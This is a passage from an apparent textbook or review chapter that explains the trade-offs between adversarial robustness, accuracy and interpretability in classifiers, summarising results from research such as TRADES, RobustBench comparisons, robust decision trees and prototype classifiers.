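Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that for some problems, no amount of data or compute can produce a classifier that is both very accurate and robust. Their example has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature:

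- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite 5% of the time.
- Many weak features vary randomly around an average that is slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single feature gives the right class only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

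An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves the weak features' average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes this classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses just that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Mixing the two strategies doesn't escape the problem. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's ordinary error is e, its robust accuracy is at most e × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, the limit is 19 times the ordinary error:

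| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

The number 19 comes from two kinds of input that look identical to the classifier. After an attack, an input from class +1 has weak features that point to −1, but its strong feature still points to +1 in 95% of cases. An ordinary input from class −1 looks the same in the 5% of cases where its strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The attacked inputs are 19 times as common (95% versus 5%), so each percentage point of error on ordinary inputs allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

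Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when they had few training examples, particularly on MNIST's handwritten digits, because the altered images served as extra data. With the full datasets, the same training made the networks less accurate.

### Why photographs may be different

Yang and colleagues argue that common image datasets do not have this conflict between robustness and accuracy, because their classes lie too far apart. In each dataset, they found the closest pair of training images with different labels, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value.

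| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

If the smallest distance between genuine images of different classes is more than twice the attack size, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. One that works gives each image the class of the nearest genuine image. With a smallest distance of 0.212 and an attack size of 0.031, an attacked photograph of a dog is at most 0.031 from the original and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any genuine image in another class, so the classifier still labels it "dog".

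But building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. With only the 50,000 training photographs, a new photograph of a dog might be closer to a known cat (at a distance of 0.3) than to any known dog (0.4). The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it from the available data.

Yang and colleagues blame the observed loss of accuracy on training methods that generalise badly. An adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of CIFAR-10's training photographs correctly but only 83.5% of the test photographs. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on the training photographs and 44% on the test photographs. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised ordinary accuracy on the house-number images from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10,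 it raised ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points and left robust accuracy about the same.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data and the attack. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the classes overlap, since any value of a weak feature can occur in either class, and the attack is as large as the distance between the class averages. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes don't overlap and that the attack is too small to cross the gap between them.

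Loan data doesn't fit the second assumption. Two applicants with the same 20 features can have different outcomes, so the smallest distance between a defaulter and a non-defaulter is zero. The separation theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a robust credit model can be as accurate as an ordinary one.

### Two parts of robust error

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

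robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can move across the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. If a network classifies 90% of photographs correctly without an attack and 60% under attack, its ordinary error is 10% and its boundary error is 30%.

Reducing either ordinary error or boundary error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature between 0 and 1 whose class alternates in narrow stripes. If each stripe is 0.1 wide and the attacker can move the feature by 0.1, a classifier that follows the stripes has no ordinary error, but an attacker can push every input across a boundary. A classifier that ignores the feature and always answers "positive" is wrong half the time but has no boundary error. Its robust error is therefore 50%,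 compared with 100% for the classifier that follows the stripes.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)),

where x′ is any altered version of x within the attacker's reach. The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises predictions that change under attack, and β sets its weight. The second term doesn't use the label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 predictions' worth of compute for a TRADES step with ten attack steps, nine times as much as for an ordinary training step.

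Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with different weights:

| β | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only six points of robust accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy by another five. On MNIST, ordinary accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points over the whole range of weights, so the loss of ordinary accuracy depends heavily on the problem.

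### How large the loss is now

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would be without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The table shows averages, with losses in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against a similar ordinary network | Loss against the best ordinary model |
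|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet (attack size 4/255) | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with a similar network better isolates the effect of adversarial training, but it is approximate because about half of the matches use a related design rather than the same one. With exact matches alone, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. The averages also include models from as early as 2018, and the best recent models lose less.

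| CIFAR-10 model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | 99.5% | not reported |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Large vision transformer, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Wu, Song and colleagues describe the transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Their model is 3.7 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and an attacker can still fool it on a quarter of the photographs.

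These results take a lot of compute for such small images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million images, most of them artificial, using more than 10²¹ FLOPs, which is more than it takes to train the billion-parameter student in the earlier distillation example. From smaller runs, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited data and compute. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, a billion times as much as their best model used.

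Some of the remaining error may come from the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked photographs that their model got wrong. The three judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels, partly because people couldn't recognise the labelled object either. One attack had altered a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse". Leaving out the 727 raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The panel was small, but the finding also weakens the argument from class separation, because an altered horse can look like another animal without having pixel values close to those of any photograph of that animal in the dataset.

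### Methods that improve both

More data can raise ordinary and robust accuracy together. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real photographs and generated pictures. Ordinary accuracy rose from 77.2% with real photographs alone to 94.4% with 90% generated pictures, and robust accuracy rose from 56.9% to 73.8%. These tests used a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The results fit Yang and colleagues' view that much of the accuracy loss comes from poor generalisation, not from a conflict in the data.

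A larger network and longer training also improved both measures, so extra compute made up for some of the lost accuracy. The smaller transformer reached 94.4% and 71.3% after 2,000 epochs, and the larger one reached 95.8% and 75.0% after 10,000. At the usual 50,000 images per epoch, the longer run covers 500 million images and takes about 43 hours at the reported speed on a cluster of Google's TPU chips.

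ImageNet shows a similar pattern. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for two robust networks with the same design and 87.8 million parameters each, tested on the same 1,000 photographs. The 2022 network had an ordinary accuracy of 75.3% and a robust accuracy of 38.8%, while the 2024 network had 79.1% and 53.1%. The trade-off a network shows under one training method is therefore not fixed by its design.

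In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) instead limit which pixels the attack may change during training. A person or another network marks the pixels that matter most for the classification, and the attack leaves those unchanged, so the network can still learn from useful but fragile details. They report that ordinary accuracy rises, robust accuracy holds steady or improves, and the benefit is largest against weak attacks. When a network marks the pixels, they use the gradients of one already trained adversarially, because robust networks tend to have more interpretable gradients. That adds a second compute-heavy training run unless such a network already exists.

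Wang and colleagues take a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and adversarially train only the 5% or so of its weights with the largest gradients under attack. On CIFAR-10, this gave one transformer higher robust accuracy than adversarially training all its weights. It also beat LoRA, a common way to train a small number of added weights, by 3.0 points of ordinary accuracy and 2.8 points of robust accuracy. The method saves memory but not FLOPs, because each step still computes the full gradient before discarding most of it.

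## Can a model be robust, interpretable and accurate at once?

A bank that uses a model to check identity cards wants it to classify genuine photographs correctly, resist forgers, and let staff see why it rejected a card. Adversarial training helps against forgers, and with photographs it also makes a network somewhat easier to explain, although it was not designed for this.

### Robust image networks have clearer gradients

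A saliency map shows each pixel's gradient as brightness, so a person can see which parts of a photograph most affect the output. Maps from ordinary networks tend to look like scattered noise. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared them with maps from adversarially trained networks. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated each map was. The index is 0 if every pixel has an equal gradient and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it. They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from 1 to 5.

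| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% |
| Gini index on CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Rating: "sufficient information" | 2.08 | 2.99 |
| Rating: "I trust the classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 |

The ratings also cover Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They measure how convincing the maps look, not their fidelity. Bhusal and colleagues tested fidelity by removing the pixels with the largest gradients and measuring how far accuracy fell. The fidelity score rose only from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and dropped slightly on Fashion-MNIST, so trust grew much more than fidelity.

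A developer can also penalise large gradients directly in the training loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that this made gradients easier to read as reasons for a prediction. The penalised networks also resisted attacks designed to fool other networks, though this was a fairly mild test because such attacks are easier to resist than those designed for the network itself. When attacks on the penalised networks succeeded, people found the resulting mistakes more reasonable.

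### Why the two might go together

One explanation is the shape of the usual attack, which can change every pixel by up to ε. Such an attack can move a linear model's output by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Suppose two linear models fit the data equally well, one with weights of 1 and 0 on two pixels and the other with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. With an ε of 0.1, the attacker can move the first model's output by 0.10 and the second's by 0.14. Adversarial training therefore favours the first model, which ignores one pixel. If the limit of 0.1 instead applied to the straight-line (Euclidean) length of the whole change, the attacker could move both outputs by 0.10, and neither model would have an advantage.

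*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the attack shrinks at a suitable rate, training approaches a classifier that has the lowest possible loss and, among such classifiers, minimizes a combination of average gradient size and complexity. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training, not the usual version.

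Experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit the theory. Training against very small attacks made gradients sparser and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training. Training against attacks limited by Euclidean (straight-line) distance did not make gradients sparser. A developer who mainly wants cleaner saliency maps may therefore lose little accuracy by training against very small attacks, but the network will have less protection against larger ones.

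*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, which is the overlap between features that also makes language models hard to read. If the feature "cat's ear" overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, an attacker who raises each of those by 0.05 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25 to "cat's ear", even though the picture contains no ear. Reducing the overlap should therefore make a network both more robust and easier to read.

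The experiments used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a network can store more features than it has numbers, which is called superposition, and it packs in more when each feature is rarely active. Across 30 networks that varied in how often features were active, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

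The evidence from real networks is weaker because nobody can set their superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image network, with different levels of robustness. The more robust the network, the better an autoencoder with a fixed number of active features could reconstruct its activity. Less superposition would explain this, but the activity of more robust networks might also vary in fewer ways, which would make it easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks exploit overlaps between features.

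If superposition is the main cause, robustness and interpretability rise together but accuracy falls, because removing superposition takes away a network's ability to imitate a much larger one. A developer might recover the lost accuracy with a bigger network, which would fit the gains from larger robust networks on CIFAR-10.

### Text, speech and tables

Cresswell (2025) warns in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that the link between robustness and interpretability does not extend to all kinds of data. In text and speech, the features that withstand an attack do not correspond in the same way to patterns people recognise. For these data, adversarial training can make a model's behaviour harder to explain and its explanations less faithful.

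One likely reason is that people barely notice small changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore them becomes more like human vision. Other data has no such natural definition of "small". Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and an extra £1,000 of debt may matter far more to one borrower than to another.

### How large a robust tree has to be

A saliency map is still a post hoc explanation of a black box. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, ask when a decision tree can be accurate, robust and small. Separation between classes guarantees that an accurate and robust classifier exists, and they study whether it also guarantees a small tree.

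"Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation" scales each of d features to run from −1 to 1 and calls the data r-separated if every two records with different labels differ by at least 2r in some feature. For such data, it proves that a tree at most 6d/r questions deep can classify every training record correctly. The proof cuts each feature into intervals about r wide, so the cells of the resulting grid are too small to contain both classes. The tree also gives the same answer when a training record is changed slightly. However, with 20 features and an r of 0.1, the bound allows up to 1,200 questions for a single prediction.

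The lower bound uses d yes/no features, coded as 1 and −1, and a label that depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd. Records with different labels differ by 2 in at least one feature, so the data is 1-separated, which is as far apart as classes can be on this scale. But if a branch of the tree doesn't test every feature, half the records that reach its end have each label, so the tree is right on only half of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that a tree with accuracy 0.5 + γ must have size at least γ × 2^d. With 20 features, 60% accuracy requires a tree of size at least about 105,000, and a tree of size 100 can't exceed about 50.01% accuracy.

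Even perfect separation therefore doesn't guarantee that a short tree will be useful. Tree size is also an imperfect measure of interpretability, because a person can easily understand the rule "approve if the number of yes answers is odd", even though it takes a large tree to represent.

### A points card with a guarantee

The result is much better if a weighted sum of the features can separate the classes. Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, and the sum is at least γ for every positive record and at most −γ for every negative one. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that a single question of the form "is this feature at least t?" can then classify about ½ + γ/2 of the records correctly, even if some records count more than others.

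An averaging argument shows why. Suppose we flip the features that have negative weights, so that all the weights are positive, and then pick a feature with probability equal to its weight and a cut-off at random between −1 and 1. A feature with value x passes the cut-off with probability (1 + x)/2. For a positive record, the average chance of a correct answer is therefore at least (1 + γ)/2, and the same holds for negative records. At least one question must do as well as the average, so if γ is 0.1, some question is right about 55% of the time.

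A standard tree algorithm can combine such questions into an accurate tree whose size doesn't depend on the number of features. But the tree may not be robust, since a small change to the feature in the first question can send a record down a completely different branch. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore build a points card, using an algorithm called BBM-RS:

1. Shift every training record towards the opposite class by a small amount τ in every feature.
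2. Find the question that best separates the classes and add it to the card, worth one point.
3. Change how much each record counts, using a method called boosting, and repeat step 2.
4. Classify a record as positive if it earns at least half of the points.

The card needs a number of questions proportional to ln(1/ε)/γ² to reach an error of ε. It is robust because raising a feature can never lower the score. The worst attack on a positive record therefore lowers every feature by the full amount, as the first step does. A card that classifies the shifted record correctly also withstands every smaller attack. If the shift is γ/2, half of the original margin remains, so the guarantee allows for four times as many questions. In theory, a more robust card may have to be longer.

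The guarantee is of little use for most real tabular datasets. After Moshkovitz and colleagues removed the records that prevented a linear separation, γ was only 0.0003 on a heart disease dataset, which makes 1/γ² about 11 million. On FICO's credit data, they had to remove 30% of the records. They also ran the algorithm on all 13 full datasets, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The table shows the number of questions or conditions in each model and the average size of the smallest change to the input that altered a prediction, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

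| Dataset | Model | Parts | Accuracy | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Ordinary tree | 20.3 | 76% | 0.23 |
| | Robust tree | 13.6 | 79% | 0.31 |
| | BBM-RS card | 9.5 | 82% | 0.32 |
| Spam | Ordinary tree | 153.9 | 92% | 0.00 |
| | Robust tree | 72.3 | 87% | 0.04 |
| | BBM-RS card | 5.6 | 79% | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | Ordinary tree | 31.2 | 74% | 0.08 |
| | Robust tree | 27.9 | 73% | 0.08 |
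| | BBM-RS card | 2.1 | 65% | 0.15 |
| FICO credit | Ordinary tree | 30.6 | 71% | 0.50 |
| | Robust tree | 59.6 | 71% | 0.50 |
| | BBM-RS card | 11.8 | 72% | 0.50 |

The card did best on all three measures for heart disease. On spam, it was far shorter than the ordinary tree but 13 points less accurate. On diabetes, its 65% accuracy was no better than predicting the more common answer for everyone. The card's accuracy was the best, or within three points of the best, on nine of the 13 datasets.

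The robustness figure in the seemingly ideal credit result means little. All the features in that version of the data are yes/no answers coded as 0 and 1, with cut-offs halfway between, so every model except a card from an older method scores 0.50. An applicant who changes a single answer could still change the decision.

Robust cards were also shorter in practice. On the spam data, raising τ from 0 to 0.25 cut the card from 22.5 parts to 2.3 and raised the smallest change from 0.006 to 0.33. The cards are probably shorter because the algorithm stops once no question is right more than 51% of the time, and a large shift leaves few questions above that threshold.

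### Prototypes with limited sensitivity

A nearest-prototype classifier compares an image with a typical example of each class and chooses the closest. Its robustness is easy to calculate. If the right prototype is at a distance of 1 and the nearest wrong one is at 3, the image can move by up to (3 − 1)/2 = 1 without changing the answer. But for photographs, such distances are useful only after a network has transformed the images. The network may turn a tiny change in pixels into a large move. If it stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the photograph can move by up to 1/L without changing the answer.

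*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) encourages a small L by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the network if the noisy copy moves too far. This takes one extra copy per image rather than a series of attack steps, so it needs much less compute than adversarial training. The table compares prototype classifiers with and without the penalty. The last two columns show the average straight-line size of the change needed to fool them.

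| Data | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Change without | Change with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes) | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

On MNIST, the penalised classifier was right about 53% of the time when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.20, while networks without the penalty were almost always wrong. On CIFAR-10, it was the most robust of six models under two attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but it showed no gain under an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. On Imagenette, its accuracy fell to 10.8% under a single-step attack of 17/255. Khan and colleagues accept that robustness on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette is still too low, because such small changes would not alter a person's answer.

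The penalty also doesn't enforce the limit on L. At the chosen settings, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded the limit, so the formula gives no guarantee for these networks. Khan and colleagues describe an older prototype classifier by Voráček and Hein that does have a guarantee. It was 80.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, and its guarantee held for 40.5% of photographs. That guarantee covers image changes up to a limit set by a perceptual measure, so the 40.5% isn't comparable with results for pixel attacks.

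Khan and colleagues consider their model interpretable because each prototype is an image people can look at. They did not test whether people understood the model's decisions, and the network that measures similarity is still a black box.

### Musical concepts

An interpretable design may provide some robustness without special training. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tests a concept bottleneck model that predicts the emotions in film music. The model first rates seven musical qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then combines the ratings linearly into scores for eight emotions. The paper compares it with black boxes, including one with the same layers but no named concepts.

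| Model | Correlation with listeners' ratings | Increase in error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.73 | Large |
| Black box with an unnamed bottleneck | 0.70 | Large |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.67 | Small |
| Black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 | Small |
| Unnamed bottleneck, adversarially trained | 0.66 | Small |

The interpretable model roughly matched the adversarially trained ones in accuracy and robustness, without their extra compute. For adversarial training, Hoedt and colleagues attacked the training music in every fifth pass with up to 50 steps, which by a rough count makes training take about 11 times as long.

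The concepts may not be the only reason the interpretable model was more robust, though. It also learned from 5,000 music clips rated for the seven qualities, while the black boxes learned only from the 360 clips in the emotion data. Extra data can improve robustness by itself. The difference from the black boxes was statistically significant, but the test appears to count 36 clips in ten training runs as 360 separate observations, which would overstate the certainty. In preliminary experiments, adversarial training made the interpretable model even more robust but further reduced its accuracy.

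### A generative classifier

A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a new image, whereas an ordinary classifier learns what distinguishes one class from another. In *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) attached a generative classifier to the early layers of VGG16, an older image network. The hybrid was 92.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Under a 30-step attack, its accuracy was above 80% at an attack size of 0.05 and about 50% at 0.1.

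These figures are probably too optimistic. The classifier draws random numbers when it makes a prediction, which can hide the direction an attacker needs, and Zhao and colleagues used only two standard attacks. Khan and colleagues cite a study that re-tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight of them.

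To measure interpretability, Zhao and colleagues replaced the 30% of pixels with the highest attributions, retrained the model and recorded the loss of accuracy. The hybrid scored 0.74 and VGG16 0.48, which suggests that the hybrid's attributions picked out pixels it needed, although no person could follow its calculations. Their other two measures of interpretability were the size of the change and the number of steps needed to fool the model. Both measure robustness, so it is not surprising that they found robustness and interpretability to be correlated.

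The method also did poorly on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. The kind of hybrid that had been more robust and interpretable on the smaller datasets was only 47% accurate on this one. A version that used more of the original network reached 69%, but Zhao and colleagues did not test either version against adversarial attacks.

### When the explanation changes but the prediction doesn't

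A model with stable predictions can still have unstable explanations. In the earlier loan example, debt stopped raising the predicted risk at £40,000. The gradient is 0.5 for someone who owes £39,900 and zero for someone who owes £40,100, although their predicted risks differ by only 0.05 points. Cresswell cites work in which attackers exploited this kind of weakness to change an explanation greatly without changing the prediction.

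Integrated gradients is steadier here and gives debt 19.95 points for the first applicant and 20 for the second. For a single-layer model, Bhusal and colleagues show that the stability of a plain gradient depends on how sharply the output curves. Robustness concerns the output's value, so a robust model's output can still curve sharply.

In these experiments, adversarial training made saliency maps less sensitive to random noise in the image, but the maps changed more relative to changes in the output. On Fashion-MNIST, this measure of instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1. Blurring the network's internal features during training and use lowered it to 11.8. On CIFAR-10, the blur made almost no difference (2.55 without, 2.54 with). Still, 58% of people chose the blurred network's maps as the easiest to understand, while 27% chose those of the plain adversarially trained network. On Imagenette,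 however, the blur lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 66.6%.

The blur adds little compute, but the adversarial training used with it takes about 28 times the FLOPs of ordinary training at the 40 attack steps used on CIFAR-10.

Another option is to smooth each explanation, without changing the model, by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. If the noise in the loan example has a standard deviation of £5,000, about half of the copies for either applicant fall below £40,000, and both averaged gradients are about 0.25. With 50 copies, this takes 2.4 million FLOPs on the bank's network, as much as integrated gradients. The smoothed gradient describes the model's average behaviour across a range of debts, so the explanation is more stable but loses some fidelity.

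A guarantee takes far more compute because it must also account for the error from using a limited number of copies. Suppose the bank wants to be 99% sure that all 20 averages are off by at most 1% of the gradients' possible range. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, then requires about 41,000 copies, or 2 billion FLOPs. That is still quick for a network this small, but if each pass took a second, one explanation would take more than 11 hours. Allowing an error of 5% reduces the number of copies to about 1,700.

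Prototype classifiers can avoid this work. Khan and colleagues report that calculating their guarantees for a whole test set takes about as long as guaranteeing one CIFAR-10 prediction by averaging over noisy copies of the image. These guarantees cover predictions, but when each class has only one prototype, the closest prototype can't change unless the prediction does, so the same guarantee also covers the explanation, provided that the limit on L holds.

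### Which goal gives way

The clearest examples of models that are robust, interpretable and accurate are a points card for 270 heart patients and a prototype classifier for handwritten digits, both of them small. The music model is a weaker example because it was less accurate than the best black box.

On photographs, a robust model loses accuracy if it also has to be interpretable by design. Khan and colleagues' classifier is 19 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best robust transformer, partly because its network is tiny. If the bank needs its identity-card checker to be accurate and robust, it will have to use a black box and accept saliency maps as explanations. For loans, a short scorecard can be as accurate as other models, but resistance to small numerical changes helps little when an applicant can change a whole answer.
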